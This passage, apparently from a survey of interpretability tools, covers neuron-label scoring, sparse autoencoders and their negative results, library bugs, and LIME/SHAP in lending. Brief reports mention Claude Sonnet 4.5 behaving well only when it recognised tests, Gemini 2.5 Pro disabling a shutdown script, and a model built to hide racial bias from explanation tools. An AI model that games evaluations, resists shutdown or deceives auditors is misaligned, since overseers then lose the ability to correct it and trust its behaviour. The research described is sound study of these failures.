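An "explainer" model then wrote a short description based on 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the strongly activating words marked. Because a single attempt is often poor, Choi and colleagues generated 25 descriptions for each list. In one of their examples, a neuron responds to "ab" in words such as "stab" and "LAB". The best of five descriptions scored 0.86, and the worst, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01.

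To get these scores, a second model, the simulator, reads the description and some new text. Without seeing the neuron's activations, it predicts one for each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose the description is "deadlines for submissions" and the text is "Submissions are due September". The real activations on the four words are 0, 0, 6 and 10, and the simulator predicts 0, 4, 4 and 8. Both lists average 4. The top of the fraction is 16 + 0 + 0 + 24 = 40, the bottom is √(72 × 32) = 48, and the score is 0.83. Predictions of 0, 2, 2 and 4 would get the same score, because correlation ignores overall scale.

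Choi and colleagues tested each description on the 20 most activating excerpts from a fresh set of texts, plus five random excerpts, and kept the highest-scoring description. The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

EleutherAI found cheaper ways to score feature labels. In "detection", a judge model reads a label and several texts and decides which texts contain the feature. In "fuzzing", some words in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature for "tight end", a position in American football. The judge should accept a text with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" marked. EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300 with an open model, compared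 with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### What a score of 0.61 does not show

A Transluce researcher who had scored best of four experts in a trial wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons, and could see each description's score and revise it. The human descriptions averaged 0.55 and the automatic ones 0.61.

Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on machine-written descriptions similar to those it scored, which might have favoured the automatic descriptions. They therefore repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that had no such training. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activation, and one of 0.38 for about 14%. The descriptions were the same in both tests, so the score depends heavily on the model that predicts the activations.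 *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about automatic labelling in general, attributing most of the variance in scores to choices in the pipeline.

The result is weak evidence that machines understand neurons better than people do, because the person tried about three descriptions per neuron and the machine tried 25. In Neuronpedia's old game, half of the players' explanations had scored higher than GPT-4's. But in *Automating interpretability with agents*, human experts scored 58% and Delphi scored 84%, even though the experts could test their own prompts and steer the model. The paper suggests that the features themselves may limit how high any description can score. The experts may also have learned things about the features that this kind of test does not measure.

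A description that is too broad can also score highly. If a neuron responds only to cats and its description is "animals", the top excerpts are full of cats and the simulator does well. Choi and colleagues included five random excerpts to catch this, but those may not mention any other animal. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested scoring methods by adding wrong inputs to the set a description covers, which should lower the score. The method Choi and colleagues used, correlation on top and random examples, failed this test.

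The score gives little information about weaker activations, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge sometimes mattered for the behaviour they wanted to explain. It also does not measure a neuron's effect on the output, so a label can miss that a neuron promotes "John".

Averages over many features can mislead too, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out. Suppose 95 features score 0.8 and are each active on one token in 1,000, while five score 0.1 and are each active on one token in five. The plain average is 0.77. Weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers the average to 0.16, because most of the features active at any moment are poorly explained.

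Transluce built the database for an interface where people can look up the neurons behind an answer and edit groups of them to change it. Early users found previously unknown spurious associations behind some of Llama's mistakes. They also found neurons with "bible" labels that were active on unrelated text. The descriptions cover only this model from 2024, though Transluce's later research on circuits also used individual neurons.

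### What users see first

Most people who look up a neuron see the texts that activate it most. This worked reasonably well for GPT-2, but many newer models, including Llama, use gated neurons, which compute two numbers, g and u, where older neurons computed one. The activation is

a = Swish(g) · u, with Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers, never below about −0.28. A positive activation can therefore come from two positive numbers or two negative ones. If g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7, but if g = −1 and u = −2, it is only about 0.54, so the strongest positive activations in a list will almost all come from two positive numbers.

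In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a viewer that shows examples for each combination of signs. They used it to examine a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B that can push the output towards "again". When both numbers were positive, they found no obvious pattern in the strongest examples. When both were negative, which happened 17% of the time, "again" was often the right next word or at least plausible. A user of an ordinary viewer would have missed this and might have concluded that the neuron was meaningless. Transluce's database has the same weakness, because it separates positive activations from negative ones but puts both kinds of positive activation in one list.

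It is even easier to read too much into labels than into lists of examples. Neuronpedia's older labels were often long and vague, partly because the labelling model was given only the activating tokens. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that the old method labelled "citation numbers". In every example, the token after the activating one was "8", so the feature was evidently predicting an 8. Lin's new method also gives the labelling model the tokens that come next and those the feature promotes, and instructs it to use as few words as possible. The new method labelled this feature "say 8" and another "cities".

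These labels are improvements, but a single word doesn't show how well it fits the feature. Lin made them the default for part of a Gemma model, so people see them when they point at a feature in a graph of the model's reasoning. He warned that the method might miss subtle patterns in longer texts, though he had not found an example. On Neuronpedia's page for one GPT-2 feature, GPT-3.5's label is "error corrections in news articles" and GPT-4o mini's is "corrections or clarifications to previously stated information". A correction in a textbook fits only the second label, but a reader who saw just one of the two would have no reason to question it.

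The choice of model has a similar effect. Researchers have studied GPT-2 Small in great detail because the tools support it and it runs on almost any computer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, warns that GPT-2 Small may work in qualitatively different ways from larger models. On the task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Pythia-70M, the smallest Pythia model, was right 30% to 67% of the time, while the four larger Pythia models were right at least 92.9% of the time. Several of its other measurements also differed from theirs. Conclusions drawn from Pythia-70M alone could therefore fail even for the Pythia model with 160 million weights.

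*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that even a wide selection of available models is not a representative sample of possible ones, because developers build models for particular research or commercial purposes. The range is growing, though, and Neuronpedia now has data for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### Shared bugs and shared checks

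Before version 3.0, TransformerLens ran its developers' rewritten version of each model instead of the original code. The rewritten models shared one design, so that an experiment written for GPT-2 would also run on Llama. Larson now calls any difference from the original "a latent source of bugs". According to the library's *Releases* page, version 2.8.1 corrected a setting that affects how Llama 3.1 represents the positions of words, so people who had studied the model with an earlier version had, in effect, studied a slightly different one.

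Version 3.0 runs the original code from Hugging Face, the main public source of open models, and adds ways to read and change the activations. This avoids errors from copying the code, but changes at Hugging Face can break experiments. Dumas (2025) describes one case in *nnterp*. Layers in Llama and Qwen used to return a package of results with the activations first, but after an update they returned only the activations. Code that still took the first item would get the activations for only the first prompt in a batch, with no error message. Dumas writes that the change caused "silent bugs in many interpretability experiments", but gives no count.

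The same bug can also turn up in more than one tool. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, the user louislichen reported that circuit-tracer, the library behind Neuronpedia's reasoning graphs, gave different results depending on whether prompts were run together or one at a time. Someone had already reported a very similar problem in TransformerLens.

Results can differ between tools even when neither has a bug. TransformerLens puts a special token at the start of every text by default, and Hugging Face's software does not. Older versions of TransformerLens also shifted many models' activations so that each list averaged zero. In the toy model from the logit lens example, the list (5, 1, 5, 1) would become (2, −2, 2, −2). LayerNorm turns both into (1, −1, 1, −1), so the prediction is the same, but a researcher reporting the first number would report 5 without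 the shift and 2 with it. Version 3.0 leaves the activations as they are unless the user asks for the old processing.

Shared tools also make such problems much easier to find. If every researcher wrote private code, each would have to discover the Hugging Face change alone. Dumas's free library nnterp runs a few basic tests whenever it loads a model, such as checking whether an edit to the activations changes the output. These tests caught the problem on the day of the update. When Lin wrote a new engine for Neuronpedia, he compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that the comparison revealed several wrong outputs in the other tools, which he helped to fix.

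Free tools also make it easier to repeat other people's experiments. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports that the original study's code was scattered and many of its scripts needed major changes. The team could still load the same two models through TransformerLens, and then ran the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B as well. Toolmakers have also helped build tests that could expose weaknesses in their own products. Lin, Bloom and Chanin worked with Karvonen, Rager and colleagues on *SAEBench* (2025), which introduces a test suite for sparse autoencoders and questions how most earlier work had measured progress on them.

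These checks depend on people having time to maintain them. The automatic acceptance tests for TransformerLens's older way of loading models are currently switched off because of a technical fault, and the project's *Contributing* guide says that changes to that code are merged "essentially untested" at the acceptance level. News of a bug may also fail to reach the people who relied on the faulty version. Users can learn from a release note that a setting for Llama 3.1 was wrong, but not which papers used that setting. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) complain that corrections and failed replications are scattered across Discord servers, forum posts and private messages.

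## The rise and decline of sparse autoencoders

For about two years, much of the work with SAELens and Neuronpedia concerned sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A startup published the first promising results in December 2022. A mostly independent team and Anthropic each developed the method further in autumn 2023. But by spring 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had decided to focus on other work.

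### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in a list of a model's activations, x, and turns it into a longer list, f, in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of the matrix W_d is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts both matrices and the lists b_e and b_d to lower this loss:

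loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of f, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Every active feature raises the loss, so the SAE learns to use few of them at a time. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of W_d at 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid most of the penalty by making f tiny and the columns huge.

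In the earlier network with two neurons and three overlapping features, the directions could be (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for cats and (−0.5, −0.87) for cars. A French text unrelated to cats or cars then gives x = (1, 0). If an SAE has learned these directions, uses them in both matrices, and has zeros in b_e and b_d, then W_e x is (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so f is (1, 0, 0), which correctly identifies French as the only active feature. The reconstruction is exactly (1, 0), and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1.

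The same example shows two weaknesses. First, if the SAE lowers the French activation to 0.95, the loss becomes 0.05² + 0.095 = 0.0975, which is slightly lower, so training makes it underestimate activations. Second, a French text about cats gives x = (0.5, 0.87). The right description, (1, 1, 0), rebuilds this exactly but has a loss of 0.2. An SAE with a spare fourth feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) could rebuild it with a loss of 0.1, so the penalty favours a single feature for "French text about cats" over the two features the network really has.

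### From a forum post to the frontier labs

The general technique of sparse coding dates from the 1990s. Anthropic's superposition paper of September 2022 gave people a reason to try it on language models. Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the startup Conjecture published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) on a forum. They made up a set of feature directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and mixed a few at a time to make artificial activations. A sparse autoencoder trained on these mixtures recovered the original directions almost completely, even when it had several times as many features as it needed. This surprised them a little, since nothing in the loss requires it.

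The results were much less clear on a real language model with six layers. SAEs of different sizes often learned different features, which should not happen if each finds the model's true features. Sharkey and his coauthors described the work as preliminary and said they were posting it so that others could start.

In June 2023, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the artificial-data experiment and released the code, because Conjecture's own code was proprietary. The post mentions two further replications, one of them by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. More forum posts followed that summer, and in September Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) turned this line of work into a paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, supervised it. The other authors listed EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol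 AI Safety Centre or no affiliation.

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two Pythia models, had GPT-4 label the features, and scored the labels by how well they predicted activations. They compared 150 features with the same number of directions from other methods: single entries of the activation list, random directions, and two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). SAE features scored far higher in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Among the first five features in one layer, a feature for the letter W scored 0.55, while one labeled "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

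They also tested whether the features affected the model's output. The model should complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". They copied in feature activations from a version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", which shifted the output towards "Vanessa" with fewer changes than PCA needed. The paper later passed peer review and appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

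Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* came out a few weeks after the preprint. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, but they trained autoencoders on 8 billion data points and went up to about 131,000 features. The paper acknowledged the earlier reports. Many readers still took it as the starting point, and one reviewer of the original forum post had to be told that, given the dates, the outsiders' work could not be a reproduction of Anthropic's. Sharkey himself guessed that Conjecture's post had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months.

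The frontier labs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then trained SAEs on much larger models during 2024 and generated most of the publicity for the method. Anthropic briefly let the public chat with a version of Claude in which it had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the model mention the bridge in almost every response. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and Goodfire began selling access to features found with SAEs. Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast.

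### Early warnings

Some of the first doubts about SAEs also came from forums. In March 2024, a post that cited Conjecture's work reported that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 features describing the board in OthelloGPT, a small model trained on the game Othello.

That July, Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's real activations with an SAE's reconstruction at a single layer usually makes the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit means doing this at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

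Papers had made the damage look small by using a common measure, "loss recovered", which compares the SAE with deleting the layer's activations. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the SAE and 12 with the activations set to zero. The SAE recovers 9.8 of a possible 10, or 98%, although a difference of 0.2 can separate models trained with very different amounts of computing power. Leo Gao, the EleutherAI co-founder, agreed that the measure gives misleadingly high numbers. Nanda replied that converting losses into computing power is difficult, and that nobody really knew how to judge an SAE's quality.

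Sharkey also had regrets about his post. Its method divided the sparsity penalty by the number of features, which weakened the penalty in larger SAEs and made good settings harder to find. Logan Smith spotted this while working on the 2023 paper. The post had also given "very weak, tentative evidence" that a small model held over 100,000 features, and Sharkey felt that many people read too much into the number despite its warnings.

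### The negative results of 2025

In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that SAEs got broadly similar scores on the usual quality measures whether the network was trained or still had random weights. This held across model sizes and layers. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can find a "cat" feature that reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. A good label score is therefore poor evidence of learned computation, though the result does not make features in trained models meaningless.

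Forum readers compared the news to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. One self-described outsider wrote a forum post asking how seriously to take the news. The poster estimated that SAEs made up half of all mechanistic interpretability and doubted that so many talented people had been mistaken.

The AxBench comparison, by a mostly Stanford team, appeared the same month. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope's features, so each concept had an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it. The other methods learned from 144 machine-written examples per concept. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

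| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Bad labels explain most of the poor detection. Choosing the feature from examples instead of by its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. That score only matched a classifier that counts words, though word counts may do unusually well on machine-written text. Choosing the feature this way did not improve steering. The feature that best detects a concept is not necessarily the one that best produces it, so another feature might still steer better.

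The simple difference vector beat SAEs in about 59% of head-to-head steering comparisons, a modest lead. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) tested the larger Gemma model on material from several Stack Exchange forums and concluded that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The ranking of the weaker methods evidently depends on the set-up.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether a researcher who already has a set of ordinary probes would gain anything by adding SAE-based ones. They tried difficult conditions, such as few examples or many wrong labels, where a short list of meaningful features ought to help. SAE probes outperformed the ordinary ones on some datasets, but adding them to the set brought no consistent improvement. SAEs had also looked promising for finding mislabelled data and misleading patterns, but the team got similar results with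 simpler methods.

The same team had been more favourable in an earlier post, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* called the new results "substantially more negative". The paper passed peer review at ICML, another leading conference.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran their own test on a practical problem, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts. Some were harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. For the final test, they used datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected SAE probes to do better on this test, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

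Instead, probes on SAE features generalized worse than ordinary linear probes. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 or better on all prompts, including unfamiliar ones. A probe with one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit the training data and handled new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they had to use the SAE's reconstruction. Their scores fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded information that was useful for the task.

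Smith and colleagues could not tell why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would lack a feature for it, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. The team also noted that the comparison was slightly unfair to the SAE. They had used SAE features to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they fixed this before training the linear probe, which would otherwise probably have learned to detect question marks.

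The team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research partly because of this experiment, but also because other groups had reported similar failures in steering, probing and removing knowledge from models, while clear successes against good baselines were rare and mostly in niche settings. It suggested that the field had invested too much in this research.

### Why the comparisons took so long

These results arrived more than two years after the first forum post and well over a year after Anthropic's paper, partly because early work rarely compared SAEs with probes or prompts. The usual baselines were PCA, ICA and random directions, which also split up activations without labels, and SAEs often beat them. Omitting probes and prompts was defensible while SAEs were meant to find things nobody had thought of, since training a probe requires examples of the concept it should detect. That defense no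 longer applied once people recommended SAEs for detecting and steering concepts they could already name. ICLR also accepted the 2023 paper after peer review without such a comparison.

Researchers could also measure how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. Each new design did slightly better, which looked like progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind admit to "significant tactical errors" in spending much of 2024 on such improvements. They feel that in the first six months after Anthropic's paper, they learned little about whether SAEs could do what they had hoped.

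Attractive examples of SAE features were easy to find. Cunningham and colleagues had one for apostrophes that, when removed, made a following "s" less likely, and anyone could find more like it on Neuronpedia in an afternoon. Free tools later made SAEs easier to criticize too, because Wu and colleagues could download Gemma Scope and its labels instead of training SAEs themselves. Some toolmakers also became critics. Joseph Bloom of SAELens wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with Sharkey and others, and the paper appears in *Sparse Coding*, a list of papers from 2025.

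### The pragmatic turn

The main defence of SAEs is that they are good for discovery. Nanda, Smith and their colleagues credit SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with helping to extract a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. When a researcher already knows what to look for, Nanda and Smith's group recommends collecting examples of it rather than using an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues weakened the defence somewhat by also finding unexpected patterns in data with simpler methods, but they tested only a few kinds of discovery.

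Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. SAEs did not beat the best vector, which came from a single pair of prompts, much like Turner's "Love" and "Hate".

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted in December 2025, builds a research strategy on such cases. It recommends choosing a task with a measurable result that bears on safety, trying the simplest methods first, and developing new ones only if those fail. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the team simply read the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority over allowing the shutdown. Once the prompt made the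 priority clear, it always complied.

One commenter on the post objected to the change, arguing that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work by its expected payoff within ten years. The post concedes that this may be true but argues that most researchers already lean too far towards curiosity. Another commenter, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of genius worship. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if methods that look inside a model must always beat methods that do not, the ones that survive will be those that improve a metric, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

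Anthropic's team kept longer to the older aim of understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. That had been its main aim, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. The company also needs to explain incidents such as attacks by its models on outside computer systems.

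Researchers still work on features. Goel, Kauvar and Turner studied how to predict which features will steer a model (*Circuits Updates*, May 2026), and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after it changed its priorities. Cammarata, however, argues that networks never needed this kind of untangling.

Outsiders continue to contribute to the methods that are replacing sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's Jacobian lens has much the same purpose as the logit lens, but uses averages of how small changes in activations affect later ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that includes a correction from a LessWrong post. They released the code, and the demo runs on Neuronpedia.

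## Vendors of explanation software for businesses

Banks, insurers and hospitals buy feature-attribution software that does not need a model's internals, so the dispute over sparse autoencoders has little bearing on it. A typical loan model takes a table of facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, and predicts the chance of default. The software changes those inputs and records how the prediction changes, which gives a rough idea of what led to a rejection. A hospital can use the same approach to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence.

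Fiddler, Arthur and H2O.ai sell general platforms for building or monitoring models. Zest AI and Stratyfy focus on lending, and SolasAI on reducing discrimination. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have offered explanation functions in their cloud services. Much of this software builds on free versions of LIME and SHAP.

### How LIME works

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain one rejection, the software goes through five steps:

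1. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, each with some inputs changed.
2. It runs the bank's model on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the real applicant.
4. It fits a simple formula, with one coefficient per input, that matches the model's outputs as closely as possible on the copies with high weights.
5. It reports the inputs with the largest coefficients.

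In step 4, the software looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the bank's model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many inputs. The formula describes the model only near this applicant. If the model's output bends sharply there, or depends on combinations of inputs, a sum of separate effects will fit badly. LIME reports how good the fit is, so a careful user can see when this happens.

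### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP relies on a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. Let v(S) be the model's average output when it knows only the inputs in the set S and the software fills in the rest, for example with values from other applicants. With d inputs in total, the share of input i is

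φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The result is the average amount that input i adds across all possible orders of revealing the inputs to the model.

For example, a model with two inputs, income and credit history, might predict that an applicant's risk of default is 30 percentage points above average. Measured from that average, v(none) = 0, v(income) = 10, v(history) = 0 and v(both) = 30. If income comes first, it adds 10 and history then adds 20. If history comes first, it adds 0 and income then adds 30. Averaged over the two orders, income's share is (10 + 30)/2 = 20, and history's is (20 + 0)/2 = 10.

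The shares add up to 30, so they account for the whole gap between this applicant and the average. But if the model used typical incomes in place of this applicant's, the risk would fall by all 30 points, not just income's share of 20, because the history makes no difference on its own. The shares also don't show that low income causes people to default, or what would happen if the applicant got a raise.

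LIME would divide the same prediction differently. Suppose it only switches the two inputs on and off, and gives a weight of 1 to the real applicant, ½ to each copy with one input off, and ¼ to the copy with both off. The best-fitting coefficients are then 23.3 for income and 13.3 for history. Adding their sum of 36.7 to the formula's constant of −8.9 gives a prediction of 27.8 instead of 30. Both calculations are correct, but LIME gives more weight to the copies near the applicant, where the combination of inputs matters most.

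SHAP comes in many versions. An exact calculation with 20 inputs needs about a million sets of inputs, and some lending models have hundreds of inputs, so the software has to estimate. There are also several ways to fill in missing inputs. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions, some of which set a missing input to zero or to its average, while others drew it from real records. Drawing each input separately can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Drawing only from similar people avoids this but is hard with many inputs.

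### A model that hides its bias

LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered records, and a dishonest developer can build a model that treats those records differently from real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built such models in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Each model had a biased rule that used only race or gender, and a harmless rule that used only something like a made-up input unrelated to race. It also had a detector trained to tell real records from altered ones. The model applied the biased rule to records the detector judged real and the harmless rule to the rest.

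Slack and colleagues used data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The attack made LIME rank the harmless input as the most important for every test record in the first two datasets and for 91% in the third. For one defendant, it changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0, although race still decided the prediction.

SHAP was harder to fool. When the attack used one harmless input, it removed race or gender from first place for 84% to 100% of the test records, depending on the dataset. With two harmless inputs, the figure fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. The models built to fool SHAP also followed the biased rule on only 75% to 91% of the real records, because the detector made mistakes.

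The attack requires deliberate deception and some knowledge of the auditor's method, since a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. An auditor could also have exposed these models without explanation software, by comparing their decisions for people of different races. Still, the absence of race from a model's LIME or SHAP scores does not show that the model is free of discrimination. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to defend the two methods against this attack.

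### When the methods disagree

Different methods also often give different explanations of the same prediction, even when the model isn't designed to deceive. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the explanations disagree. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted against the applicant in one explanation and in the applicant's favour in another.

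Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed well on photographs divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to people who use such methods and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the answers, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

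*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, offers the best public evidence on which methods are right when they disagree. The researchers gave vendors the same lending models and 3,000 rejected applicants, and asked for the four inputs that did most to cause each rejection. Five companies did this task, all with some form of LIME or SHAP, and the researchers added four free versions of their own.

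To check the answers, Blattner and colleagues looked for other applicants who closely matched the rejected person on those four inputs. If the inputs explain the rejection, the model should reject most of the matches too. The table gives the share of matches that the model accepted, and how many of their four inputs two tools of the same kind had in common. The complex models are a neural network and a set of decision trees, both with hundreds of inputs, and the simple one is a logistic regression with far fewer.

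| How the tool chose four inputs | Matches accepted, complex models | Matches accepted, simple model | Inputs in common, complex models | Inputs in common, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP scores | 4% | 9% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| At random | 33% | 27% | – | – |

On the complex models, LIME was only slightly better than choosing inputs at random. SHAP did well if the tool picked the inputs with the largest positive scores, which were those that raised the predicted risk most. Some tools picked the largest scores whether positive or negative, so they could list a fact that had counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for the rejection. With those tools, the model accepted about a fifth of the matches.

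Even the good SHAP tools shared, on average, fewer than two of their four inputs on the complex models. Many of the differences were small, such as one tool picking a change in total balances and another a change in store-card balances. When Blattner and colleagues grouped similar inputs together, the average overlap rose from 1.8 to 2.25. The paid tools were not significantly better or worse than the free ones. The report does not link scores to companies, so a bank cannot use it to choose a supplier.

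Later research suggests another weakness, that the lower-ranked reasons may depend on which model is used. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found, in data on credit card defaults in Taiwan, that the strongest and weakest inputs kept much the same SHAP rank from one model to another, but the ranks of those in the middle varied considerably. A list of four reasons may well include some of these middle-ranked inputs.

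Tests of explanations can also contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine two common ones. "Sufficiency" measures how much of the prediction remains if the model has only the chosen inputs, and "comprehensiveness" measures how much the prediction drops without them. Suppose an applicant's predicted risk is 30 points above average. It would be 15 points above average with missed payments alone and 8 with income alone, so missed payments are the better explanation by sufficiency. But removing missed payments would only lower the risk to 28 points above average, because the credit score contains much of the same information, while removing income would lower it to 16, so income is better by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test depends on what the explanation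 is for, and that someone has to justify that choice each time.

Image models have problems of their own, since some heat maps of "important" pixels barely change when researchers randomise the model's weights.

### What people do with the scores

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use either SHAP or InterpretML, a package for building models that are simple enough to read directly. They had planted faults in the data. For one fault, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model predict unusually high incomes at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed anything wrong. One of the others saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their understanding of the charts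 at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. They showed about half of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the real charts. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand them at all. People with more experience were more cautious. Participants may have been less careful than usual because nothing was at stake, but they misread the charts even with a tutorial available.

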